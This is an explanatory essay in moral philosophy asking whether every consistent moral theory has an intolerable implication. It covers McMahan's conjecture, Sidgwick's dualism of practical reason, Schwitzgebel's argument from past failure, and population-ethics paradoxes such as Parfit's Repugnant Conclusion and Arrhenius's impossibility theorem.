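# Does every consistent moral theory have some monstrous implication?

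## What does the claim say, and what would establish it?

A moral theory is a set of general principles for judging which acts are right or which outcomes are better. According to utilitarianism, the best-known example, the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Philosophers test such theories partly against moral intuitions, which are judgements about cases or principles that seem true on reflection and are not inferred from a theory. Every well-known theory conflicts badly with some intuition. In an article on creating people and saving lives, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2013) wrote that there is "a real possibility" that any complete and coherent moral theory will have implications that are "intuitively intolerable".

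McMahan came to this from a specific difficulty: if bringing someone into existence with a good life benefits that person, how much should the benefit count compared with a benefit to someone who will exist anyway? If it counts for a lot, creating a person can be better than saving a life. This view also seems to lead to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. To test the view that it counts for little, McMahan compares two acts. The first creates a person who will live to 80, while a separate future person lives to 60. The second creates a different person who will live only to 40, while that same future person lives to 65. If the benefit of existing has little weight, the five extra years could outweigh the difference between creating the longer life and creating the shorter one,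 so there could be more reason to choose the second act. McMahan found that hard to accept too.

He did not offer a proof that every moral theory must have a monstrous implication. But these problems seemed to him a greater challenge to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, than the standard philosophical arguments against it.

### Incomplete, inconsistent or intolerable

In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) reads the remark as posing a choice between incompleteness, incoherence and intolerability. A theory is complete if it gives a verdict on every pair of options. An incomplete theory can avoid bad verdicts by giving no verdict in some cases. For instance, it might rank populations of the same size but not populations of different sizes. A theory is consistent if it never implies both a claim and its denial. Giving up consistency doesn't help a theory avoid intolerable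 verdicts, at least in standard logic, where a contradiction entails every statement, including those verdicts.

A ranking can also be inconsistent when each comparison looks harmless on its own. Suppose a theory ranks outcome A above B, B above C, and C above A. No two of these comparisons contradict each other, but together they contradict transitivity, the principle that an outcome better than B must also be better than everything B is better than. Many philosophers treat transitivity as part of what "better" means. Anyone who rejects it to keep the ranking has to accept that each outcome is worse than one of the others, which is itself hard to believe.

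These examples concern which outcomes are better. A theory of that subject is called an axiology, and it differs from a theory of which acts are right. Someone can think five deaths a worse outcome than one and still think it wrong to kill one person to save the five. The difference matters here because the best-known formal proofs concern axiology, while McMahan wrote about moral theories in general. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* (Cowie 2022), which defends the view that no moral claim is true, concedes this gap but doubts that it does much to protect theories of right action from the proofs. Even a philosopher who thinks that outcomes never settle which acts are right needs some view about which outcomes are better, and others have begun to restate the paradoxes directly in terms of wrong acts.

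### How firm must the intuition be?

People who use the usual method of building a moral theory, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, expect to give up some intuitions. They start with considered judgements, which are roughly those a person makes when well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. They then look for principles that fit and explain these judgements, and adjust either the principles or the judgements until the two agree. Someone who keeps an attractive principle and accepts its unwelcome implication "bites the bullet". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, even firm convictions were for Rawls only "provisional fixed points". Clashes between theories and intuitions are therefore routine, so the significance of McMahan's claim depends heavily on how strong a clash it requires.

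In its weakest form, the claim is that every complete and consistent moral theory conflicts with some intuition. This is very probably true but not very interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) calls ordinary moral opinion "a bit of a mess". Most people, for example, would let a driver turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but would not let a surgeon kill one healthy person for organs that would save five. Someone might yet find a principle that separates these two cases. But if a person's intuitions cannot all be true, no consistent theory can match them all, however good it is.

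A more serious claim is that every consistent moral theory conflicts with a very firm and widely shared intuition, which people could give up but would feel the loss of. An even more serious claim is that every such theory conflicts with an intuition nobody can give up. If that were true, reflective equilibrium would have no end point. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that nobody has reached a real equilibrium while their theory disagrees with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room".

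McMahan's word "intolerable" suggests this last claim, but there is little evidence for it. Nearly every notorious verdict has some philosopher who accepts it. Moberger cites a 2021 paper in which 29 authors declared that an acceptable theory of population need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. They may be wrong, but if 29 specialists don't think the conclusion disqualifies a theory, then some people can live with it. The version about firm and widely shared intuitions is the one worth testing.

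### A survey of theories and a theorem about all of them

One way to support that version is to look for a bad verdict in each known theory. Total utilitarianism leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism can favour adding a few people with miserable lives over adding many people whose lives are good but below the average. Any utilitarianism that judges acts one by one seems to require a surgeon to kill one person if the organs would save several others. Kant's ethics, as Kant himself applied it, forbids lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Contractualism, in versions that refuse to add up different people's complaints, can require saving one person from a great harm rather than any number from a slightly smaller one. Egoism permits any cruelty that benefits the person who commits it.

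Two approaches have fewer known monstrous implications, partly because they commit to less about what is right in particular cases. W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, that must be weighed case by case. Virtue ethics defines the right act as what a virtuous person would do. Critics complain that Ross's duties have no precise weights, and that appealing to a virtuous person often fails to specify what we must do. To the extent that these complaints are fair, the theories avoid monstrous verdicts by leaving some cases undecided.

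The survey is limited evidence because it covers only a few theories, several of which are closely related, and somebody could still publish a better theory.

An impossibility theorem sets out adequacy conditions, requirements that any acceptable theory is supposed to meet, and proves that no theory can meet them all. The result covers even theories that nobody has thought of yet, provided they fall within its assumptions. Cowie's model for this approach is Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that a few attractive principles for making collective choices are inconsistent. Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved six theorems of this kind about ranking populations.

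The two kinds of support are easy to confuse. In a later article, *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, Cowie uses both trolley cases and axiology to argue that people cannot keep all their firm moral convictions. Axiology has theorems to support this, but the argument from trolley cases rests on the poor performance of the principles tried so far and a guess that any replacement would do no better. That guess may be right, but it doesn't establish that people cannot keep all these convictions.

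Even a theorem leaves a good deal open, as a small example shows. Take three sentences:

1. What a person has most reason to do is always whatever produces the most happiness overall.
2. What a person has most reason to do is always whatever produces the most happiness for that person.
3. Sometimes the act that produces the most happiness overall is not the act that is best for the person doing it.

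The three sentences cannot all be true. If they were, a soldier who could save a platoon by dying would have most reason to do it and most reason not to. Yet any two of them are consistent, and together imply that the third is false. A utilitarian rejects the sentence about the person's own happiness, and an egoist rejects the one about overall happiness. Someone who believes in a just God who repays every sacrifice can keep both and deny that they ever conflict. Deciding which sentence to reject takes something more than logic.

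Probability adds a little more. If *n* claims cannot all be true, then the probabilities that each is false must sum to at least 1. Writing *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for one's confidence in each claim:

(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ) ≥ 1

Average confidence in the three sentences can therefore be no higher than two thirds. For a theorem with five conditions, the limit is four fifths. But a person need not doubt all the conditions equally. They can be nearly sure of four and use them as premises against the fifth, and Moberger thinks this may be the sensible response when one condition is clearly weaker than the rest.

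A theory that breaks a condition also doesn't necessarily have a monstrous implication. The conditions are meant to hold for all possible populations, so one odd counterexample makes a condition false. Moberger compares such a condition to Newtonian mechanics, which is false but still nearly true. To get from a theorem to McMahan's claim, one must also show that every way of breaking each condition is intolerable. This looks easy for some conditions. Under one of Arrhenius's, if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, then the first population is better. It is hard to imagine a tolerable exception to that, but other conditions are more open to dispute.

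### Sidgwick's contradiction

The three sentences are, roughly, those of Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher who tried in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) to reconcile the main ways in which people reason about what they ought to do. He thought that utilitarianism could absorb the rules of commonsense morality, the mix of duties and permissions that most people accept before theorising, but he could not make it absorb egoism. In an essay of 1889, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) quotes, he wrote that he ought to sacrifice his own happiness whenever others would gain more than he lost, and also that it would be irrational to sacrifice any of it without getting it back at some time. Both convictions seemed to him as clear and certain as introspection could make them.

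Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason. *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) identifies two problems with it. When the principles conflict, reason gives no guidance about what to do all things considered, and the conflict also shows that the principles cannot both be self-evident. Sidgwick took this hard. Harrison (2001) recounts in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism* that Sidgwick's first edition closed with the "Cosmos of Duty" reduced "to a Chaos", and that its last word was "failure". Sidgwick cut that ending three years later without solving the problem. He spent much of his life on psychical research, partly in the hope that evidence of survival after death would support the idea that duty and happiness finally agree, but he never got the proof he wanted.

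Sidgwick's dualism is an imperfect precedent for McMahan's claim. Brink (1988), in *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, argues that Sidgwick's considered view was that utilitarianism is the correct theory of morality and egoism the correct theory of individual rationality. If so, morality itself is consistent, and the problem is whether it is always rational to be moral. Others have tried to resolve the contradiction, which Sidgwick thought ruinous. Parfit replaced "most reason" with the weaker idea of sufficient reason. He held that when the impartially best act differs from the act that is better for oneself, a person often has sufficient reason to do either. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reject the egoistic principle, arguing that evolution would have made people believe it whether or not it was true. Skelton (2025) takes up the dualism again in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, and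 philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

### Schwitzgebel's argument from past failure

Sidgwick could state the principles that clashed, whereas Schwitzgebel (2014), in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, argues from a track record. He observes that nobody has ever built a wide-ranging system of metaphysics, the study of what fundamentally exists and how such things as mind, body and causation are related, that agrees with common sense throughout. Aristotle and G. E. Moore seem the most likely exceptions, but Aristotle expected his conclusions to strike untrained people as strange, and Moore, the fiercest defender of common sense, could not hold on to all of it once he worked out his own views in detail. Schwitzgebel takes this record as evidence for "universal bizarreness", his term for the view that any well-developed metaphysical theory of the mind will inevitably conflict sharply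 with common sense.

Pain illustrates how the conflict arises. If pain is a particular brain state, a creature made of different materials could never feel pain, however much it screamed. If pain is whatever state plays the right causal role, a suitably arranged system of beer cans and windmills could be in pain. More elaborate theories avoid both results but have other odd implications.

Schwitzgebel considers three explanations of the record. The first is that a fully commonsensical system would be too dull for anyone to bother with, but then at least a few philosophers should have wanted one. The second is that such a system exists and nobody has found it yet, which he regards as wishful thinking. The third, which he prefers, is that common sense is incoherent about metaphysics, so no consistent system could respect all of it. He grants, however, that common sense could be unreliable without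 being incoherent.

Dullness is an even weaker explanation in ethics. Many philosophers have tried to develop a theory that people already half believe, including Ross and, more recently, Douglas Portmore, who calls his view "commonsense consequentialism". There is interest in such theories, but the ones proposed still have defects.

The case for incoherence, however, loses some force when applied to ethics. Schwitzgebel distrusts common sense about metaphysics because metaphysics is more like cosmology and microphysics, where common sense has done badly, than like practical dealings with objects and people, where it does fairly well. Much of ethics is practical dealings with people, so his reasoning gives little ground for suspecting that ordinary convictions about promises or cruelty are incoherent. It gives more ground for suspecting convictions about cases that involve billions of possible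 people or one chance in a trillion, since nobody's moral sense developed by handling such cases.

His conclusion is also weaker than the one McMahan needs. If common sense is incoherent, a consistent theory must reject some part of it, but people might hold that part only loosely. A bizarre truth in physics is also fairly easy to accept, because experiments can provide compelling evidence for it. Moral theories have no comparable source of evidence, and considered intuitions make up much of the data they have to explain.

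The right theory may still exist without anyone having found it yet. A longer list of failures makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Only a theorem could do that, and philosophers have come closest to one in population ethics.

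## Can any ranking of populations avoid an intolerable verdict?

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Climate policy and the decision to have a child both raise such questions. Philosophers usually simplify by giving each life a number for its welfare, or how good it is for the person living it. Suppose that a life at 100 is excellent, one at 1 is barely worth living, one at 0 is neutral and one at −100 is terrible.

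### Parfit's mere addition argument

The best-known puzzle in the field, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), leads to the Repugnant Conclusion by steps that each look harmless. It starts with 1 million people at a welfare level of 100. The first step adds another 1 million people at 40, without affecting the original million. The newcomers have lives well worth living, so it is hard to see how adding them could make the outcome worse. The second step brings everyone to 80. The original million lose 20 each and the newcomers gain 40 each. This looks like an improvement, because it raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality. If both judgements are right, 2 million people at 80 are better than 1 million at 100.

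The next round adds 2 million people at 32 and brings everyone to 64. Each round doubles the population and multiplies welfare by 0.8, so after *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ million people at 100 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| 1 | 2 million | 80 | 160 million |
| 5 | 32 million | 32.8 | 1.05 billion |
| 10 | 1.02 billion | 10.7 | 11 billion |
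| 20 | 1.05 trillion | 1.15 | 1.21 trillion |

By transitivity, a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living are better than a million people whose lives are excellent.

Besides transitivity, the argument needs two principles. According to Mere Addition, adding people with good lives without affecting anyone else makes an outcome at least as good. According to Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that these principles lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. If Mere Addition is weakened from "at least as good" to "not worse", the two outcomes could be incomparable, and the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows.

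*Future Generations* (Arrhenius 2000) describes the same conflict in more familiar terms. A generation can let the population grow until everyone has a poor life, or keep it smaller with everyone very well off. Most people would choose the smaller population. Now suppose that this many people are very well off, but a vast number of others also exist, with poor lives that are still worth living. This outcome seems no worse than the smaller population, since the only difference is the extra people. It also seems no better than the overpopulated future, which has about as many people, more total welfare and much less inequality. If both judgements are right, the overpopulated future is no worse than the smaller population, which contradicts the initial choice.

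Parfit later tried to reach the Repugnant Conclusion from a weaker premise, that for any population with good lives there is a better one that is much larger but whose members are slightly worse off. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, points out that this argument is invalid, because welfare could fall at every step without ever reaching the level of a life barely worth living. For example, it could fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, halving its distance from 50 each time, and never get down to 50.

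Broome's objection doesn't affect the mere addition argument, because each round of that argument cuts welfare by the same proportion. The twenty small rounds are easier to accept one at a time, but a single large round would be enough. If 99 million people at welfare level 1 are added to the original million, bringing everyone to 2 raises the total from 199 million to 200 million.

### What the main theories have to accept

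The total view ranks populations by their total welfare, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion and something worse. One million people at welfare level 100 have a total of 100 million. One million people at −100, together with 201 million people at 1, have a total of 101 million. The second population is therefore better, although it replaces a million excellent lives with a million terrible ones and adds only people whose lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion and notes that a person could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one by giving suffering extra weight. But any finite weight only raises the number of lives at 1 needed to make the second population better. If suffering counts ten times as much, that number rises from 201 million to a little over 1.1 billion.

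The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a larger population is no better if its average welfare is lower. But if 100 people are each at 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to 75. On the average view, adding the one terrible life is therefore better than adding the hundred good ones. This is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion, which *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) defines as the claim that adding people with negative welfare is better than adding people with positive welfare. The average view also implies that if everyone alive is at −100, adding people at −90 is an improvement.

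A critical-level view sets a threshold above zero and values each life by its welfare minus that threshold. If the threshold is 10, a life at 100 contributes 90 and a life at 1.15 contributes −8.85, so Parfit's trillion people make the world much worse. But lives between 0 and 10 count as negative even though they are worth living. Twenty-three people at 5 contribute −115, while one person at −100 contributes −110, so on this view adding the one terrible life is better than adding the 23. The same holds at any scale, so adding 23 million people at 5 is worse than adding a million at −100. Lowering the threshold reduces the problem but brings the view closer to the total view. At a threshold of 1, enough lives at 1.15 again outweigh any number of excellent ones.

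The average and critical-level views both reject Mere Addition, and both imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, proved that a plausible ranking rejects Mere Addition if and only if it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, adding a life just below zero makes an outcome worse by about 10, and adding a life at 5 makes it worse by 5. Adding three lives at 5 is therefore worse than adding the one slightly bad life. The average view has the same result when the existing population is large, because enough good lives below the average lower it more than one slightly bad life does. *An impossibility theorem in population axiology with weak ordering assumptions* reports that Ng and others recommend giving up Mere Addition to escape the Repugnant Conclusion. A philosopher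 who does so has to accept the Sadistic Conclusion.

Variable-value views are a compromise on which extra people matter less as the population grows, and very little once it is large. One such view multiplies the average welfare of a population of *n* people by 1000*n*/(*n* + 1000). This factor is close to *n* when *n* is very small, but it never reaches 1,000. A million people with welfare 100 score about 99,900, and no population at 1 can reach 1,000, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But for large populations it is almost the same as the average view. Adding one person at −100 to the million leaves the score at about 99,900, while adding a million people at 50 lowers it to about 75,000.

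Someone could keep the factor growing for longer, so that adding good lives still improves a large population. With this formula, the cap has to be at least about nine times the existing population for one extra life at a tenth of the average level to be an improvement, and the existing population is huge if it includes everyone who has ever lived. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) did a more careful calculation for two leading variable-value views. They assumed a very weak instance of Mere Addition and plausible figures for the size and welfare of the population across time. On these assumptions, both views were nearly the same as the total view, and their implications should trouble anyone who rejected the total view only because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

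Some rankings avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* describes a class of them that keeps the standard axioms of population economics, although no ranking can avoid both conclusions if it must also meet stronger requirements. So these two conclusions alone don't show that every ranking has an intolerable implication.

### Views that count only harm and benefit to someone

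Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, creating a happy person is no improvement, since nobody would have missed out otherwise, so the mere addition argument has less force. But the views have trouble with choices that determine who will exist. Suppose a couple can conceive a child now who will have a welfare level of 40, or wait and conceive a different child who will have a level of 90. If they don't wait, the first child has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Yet waiting seems clearly better. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

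Person-affecting views also have to specify whose interests count. If they count only people who exist now, future people's suffering doesn't matter. If they count only people who will exist whatever we do, there is no objection to creating someone who will live in agony. If they count the people who will actually exist, the verdict can depend on the choice, because a child's agony counts against creating the child only if the child is actually created.

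Many people therefore prefer an asymmetry, on which bad lives make an outcome worse but good lives don't make it better. Applied without limits, this implies that adding a billion people at 90 and one person at −10 makes the world worse, since only the bad life counts. The philosopher Christoph Fehige went further, arguing that it is intrinsically wrong to create anyone who will have even one unfulfilled preference, a rule almost any parent would violate.

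A milder idea is that adding a good life is neutral. Its defenders have to say that the worlds with and without the new person are incomparable, because they can't be equally good. Suppose Ann could exist at a welfare level of 40 or 80. If both outcomes were exactly as good as one without her, they would be exactly as good as each other, yet the outcome at 80 is better for Ann and worse for nobody. But if the worlds are incomparable, the theory can't rank the options in some of the choices that people most want help with.

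### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius's theorems apply to every transitive ranking. His earlier theorems mostly assumed that an acceptable ranking must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which some philosophers deny. The 2011 theorem does without that assumption. It has five conditions:

1. Egalitarian Dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than any population of the same size in which everyone is worse off.
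2. General Non-Extreme Priority: raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off that person is.
3. Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if it lets enough worse-off people rise to the level where that person ends up.
4. Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good.
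5. Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

Arrhenius proved that no ranking satisfies all five. His proof takes about a dozen pages. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives much shorter versions of it and of the proofs of the other five theorems.

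The argument first combines small trades into large ones. General Non-Extreme Priority allows a slight loss to one person in exchange for large gains to others. If welfare comes in small steps, repeating this trade can make the loss enormous. Suppose each step is one unit and requires a thousand beneficiaries. Lowering one person from 3 to −100 then takes 103 steps and 103,000 people, each of whom rises from a barely good life to an excellent one. Applying Non-Elitism repeatedly can likewise bring a whole group of excellent lives down to a barely good level, as long as enough worse-off people rise to that level.

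In the following chain, a simplified form of the proof, *n* is any number of excellent lives, and the barely good levels are 1, 2 and 3. Each population is at least as good as the one above it, and the last is strictly better.

| Population | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| *n* excellent lives, and *p* + *d* lives at 3 | starting point |
| *n* + *p* excellent lives, and *d* terrible lives | Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
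| *n* + *p* excellent lives, and *q* lives at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism |
| *n* + *p* + *q* lives, all at 1 or 2 | Non-Elitism, repeated |
| *n* + *p* + *q* lives, all at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |

Here *d* is the number of terrible lives that Weak Non-Sadism refers to, *p* is the number of people who must gain to make up for them, and *q* can be as large as we like. The first and last populations both contain *p* + *d* people at 3, so the choice is between adding *n* excellent lives to those people and adding *n* + *q* − *d* lives at 3. By transitivity, adding the lives at 3 is better, which is already a version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

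The last step of the proof raises some of the large group of people at 3 to excellent lives and lowers a smaller number to terrible ones. By Non-Extreme Priority, the result is at least as good. So, contrary to Weak Quality Addition, there is some existing population to which it is better to add terrible lives and very many barely good ones than to add any given number of excellent lives.

Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's original proof. Arrhenius chose the terrible lives to suit one existing population, then applied the fifth condition to a population with extra excellent lives, for which that choice might not work. Slightly strengthening the condition, so that the same terrible lives work for every existing population, fixes the proof. Thomas thinks the repaired conclusion is not much less repugnant than the one Arrhenius wanted.

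The theorem assumes little. The standard way to avoid Arrow's theorem about collective choice is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. Arrhenius already allows them, and the impossibility remains even if welfare has an exact numerical scale. The ranking also doesn't have to be complete. A theory that gives no verdict on some pairs of populations still violates one of the conditions, since each condition requires a verdict. However, giving no verdict doesn't imply anything monstrous. Someone who thinks that a million excellent lives are incomparable with a trillion barely good ones doesn't have to say that the trillion are better.

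The total view breaks only the fifth condition, and the result is close to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Average and critical-level views break the fourth, Weak Non-Sadism. How monstrous that is depends on the existing population. Suppose a trillion people exist at welfare level 100, and the options are to add a million people at −100 or to add so many at 1 that nearly everyone who ever lives has a barely good life. Someone who already thinks that adding many barely good lives can make an excellent world worse might reasonably prefer the first option. Weak Non-Sadism is therefore less secure than it looks, because much of its appeal comes from Mere Addition.

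This helps critics of the theorem less than they might hope, because a similar impossibility proof needs only the weaker condition that some population of terrible lives is worse *by itself* than any population of good lives. A critical-level view denies even this, as the comparison of a million people at −100 with 23 million at 5 showed, but few people would want to do the same. Anyone who accepts the conditions about trading one person's losses against others' gains must then either reject a principle that is very hard to doubt or accept a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

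### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest response is to accept the unwelcome verdict. The 2021 declaration on the Repugnant Conclusion, by Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors, suggests that many specialists take this option seriously. One common defence is that people picture a bad life when they try to imagine one barely worth living. This may explain some of the resistance, but Arrhenius's earlier paper, *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), argues that the problems don't essentially depend on where the line between good and bad lives falls.

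Other arguments for the conclusion don't add up welfare across people in the usual way. Suppose a trillion possible people each face two prospects. One is a guaranteed life at welfare level 1.15. The other is a lottery in which a million of them get lives at 100 and the rest never exist. If the guaranteed life is better for each of them, and what is better for each is better overall, then the trillion drab lives are better than the million excellent ones. The weak point is the assumption that a chance of existing is good for a person. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, constructs an alternative that doesn't need this assumption, and also shows that principles of the form "what is better for each is better overall", together with very minimal assumptions about prudence, imply a version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

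Spears and Budolfson (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, give a different reason to stop looking for a theory that avoids the conclusion. They argue that economists have defined the Repugnant Conclusion too narrowly, by comparing two populations as if no one else existed. Real choices always leave some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died. Once the definition allows for such people, theories that seemed to avoid the conclusion imply it.

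The average view is an example. Suppose a million people at −100 exist whatever we do. Adding a million people at 100 brings the average to 0. Adding a billion people at 1 brings it to about 0.9, so on the average view it is better to add the billion barely good lives. Given their basic axioms, Spears and Budolfson prove a result of this kind for every ranking that lets enough small benefits outweigh a large one. To cover rankings that don't let small benefits add up, they widen the definition again to include cases with a fixed number of people. They conclude that repugnance can't help us choose between theories, since all the candidates have repugnant implications.

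The wider definition is open to question. In the average-view example, the billion lives are better partly because they dilute the existing misery, and a defender of the average view could say that Parfit's original case offers no such reason. The final extension stretches the definition further. A theory that gives priority to the worst-off person, however much everyone else loses, has a counterintuitive result, but the intuition it conflicts with is not obviously the one Parfit appealed to.

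Even if Spears and Budolfson are right, their result fits McMahan's suspicion rather well. If every ranking implies something repugnant, one could conclude either that repugnance is no objection to a ranking or that every ranking has an intolerable implication, and the proof doesn't show which is correct.

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion also does not escape Arrhenius's 2011 theorem, which needs only something close to a ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It is hard to accept the first conclusion and reject the second while keeping the theorem's other conditions. Suppose 300 million people are at welfare level 1. Repeated trades of the kind used in the proof imply that, if the numbers are large enough, it is better for a small group to fall to −100 so that everyone else can rise from 1 to 2. A person who objects to that is objecting to aggregation, the adding up of benefits to different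 people, and the objection would apply even if the number of people never changed.

### Gaps between good and excellent lives

The proof can turn small losses into large ones only if a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Thomas notes a slight tension between requiring the steps to be finite in number and requiring them all to be tiny. Some philosophers think no such series of steps exists.

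Roger Crisp's example of Haydn and the oyster illustrates why. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, and the life of an oyster, which has mild, steady pleasure and lasts as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better. Many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

One can represent this by giving each life two numbers, the first for higher goods such as autonomy and love, the second for lower goods such as simple pleasure. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Counting up from (0, 1) to (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on never reaches (1, 0). If we rank populations by adding up each number separately, a million lives at (1, 0) are better than any number of lives at (0, 1), so the Repugnant Conclusion is false. The philosopher Erik Carlson has developed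 a view like this. It satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions as stated in plain language, because no loss of higher goods counts as "slight".

The obvious objection is that there may be no such gap. We could make one second of an excellent life slightly more painful, then another, and so on, lengthening the life when necessary. Each change looks slight, but enough of them would turn the life into one of constant torture. A defender of the gap has to say that one of these changes is actually very large. Carlson suggests that a little more pain might cross a threshold and destroy some important good. Perhaps it could, but goods such as friendship seem to fade gradually as pain gets worse, rather than disappear at a particular second.

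A better reply to the gap view accepts the gap but introduces risk. Even if losing one's autonomy is a large drop with nothing in between, the *chance* of losing it can rise by a tiny amount, such as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If someone had tossed a coin with that chance of landing heads a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the probability of even one head would be below 1 in 10⁷³. It seems that extra pleasure for enough other people could make up for exposing one person to such a risk. But 10¹⁰⁰ successive increases of that size make the loss certain. If extra pleasure can make up for each increase, then by transitivity enough pleasure for others makes up for a certain loss of autonomy. This is the trade that the gap was supposed to block, and versions of all six of Arrhenius's theorems follow.

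So a defender of the two-number view must accept that an almost non-existent risk to one person's autonomy outweighs any amount of extra pleasure for any number of people. This implication is less vivid than the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but it is still hard to believe, since people expose one another to much larger risks whenever they drive to the cinema.

### Populations under risk

Uncertainty is also a problem for theories that don't rely on gaps. Nobody who sets a climate policy or has a child knows exactly which people will exist as a result, whereas the original conditions behind the paradoxes compare only populations that are certain to come about. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025), in *Population ethics under risk*, show that the paradoxes also arise under uncertainty. When the familiar theories are extended to uncertain prospects, each faces risky versions of the problems it seemed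 to avoid.

The total view, for instance, never ranks a population of bad lives above a population of good ones. Its natural extension ranks prospects by expected total welfare, which means multiplying each possible total by its probability and adding the results. Suppose one option is certain to produce a million people at welfare level 100. The other is a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of producing a million people at −100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of producing 200 billion people at 1. The gamble's expected total is −99.9 million plus 200 million, or 100.1 million, slightly more than the certain 100 million. The extended view therefore ranks the gamble higher, even though it will almost certainly lead to a million terrible lives and no good ones. If the large population were larger still, the gamble could rank higher even with a smaller chance of producing that population.

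Arrhenius and Stefánsson also show how to extend any impossibility theorem about populations to risky prospects. They use State-Wise Dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, the same population will exist whatever we choose, but if it lands tails, our choice determines which of two populations exists. State-Wise Dominance implies that the better choice is the one that gives the better population on tails. Each comparison in the original theorem therefore has a counterpart involving a coin toss, and these counterparts lead to the same contradiction. Giving up State-Wise Dominance would block this extension, but it would also mean sometimes rejecting a prospect that could not turn out worse.

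### When every available act is wrong

The theorems all rely on transitivity. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued, partly from cases like these, that "better than" is not transitive. If they are right, every judgement in Parfit's argument could be true without the trillion drab lives being better than the million excellent ones. Philosophers dispute whether transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", but Arrhenius has a reply that doesn't depend on the answer. He restates the theorems in terms of what one ought to choose, without appealing to transitivity, and derives a situation in which every available act is wrong.

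A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose someone must choose one of three futures:

- A: a million people at 100.
- B: the same million people at 101, and another 100 million people at 1.
- C: all of those 101 million people at 3.

It seems wrong to choose A when B is available, since B is better for everyone in A and the extra people have lives worth living. It seems wrong to choose B when C is available, since C has the same people, no inequality, and a total of 303 million instead of 201 million. And if the Repugnant Conclusion is false, it seems wrong to choose C when A is available, so every option seems wrong when all three are available. Arrhenius's premises are weaker than these three judgements, but they lead to the same kind of result.

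The most promising way out is to let the wrongness of an act depend on all the available options. Perhaps choosing A instead of B is wrong when they are the only options, but not when C is also available. With C available, the extra people in B could complain that they might have lived at 3, which could be a good reason to avoid B. A person could then choose A without doing anything wrong.

This escape also has a drawback. According to *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, Stewart (2021) replaced transitivity in Ng's argument with a principle about choice called Path Independence. It requires that splitting a set of options into smaller sets, choosing from each, and then choosing among the winners give the same result as choosing from the whole set at once. Combined with this principle, Mere Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism still imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone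 who escapes by making wrongness depend on the available options therefore has to accept that the order in which they consider those options can change which future they choose. That is awkward, but not monstrous in the way the Very Repugnant Conclusion is.

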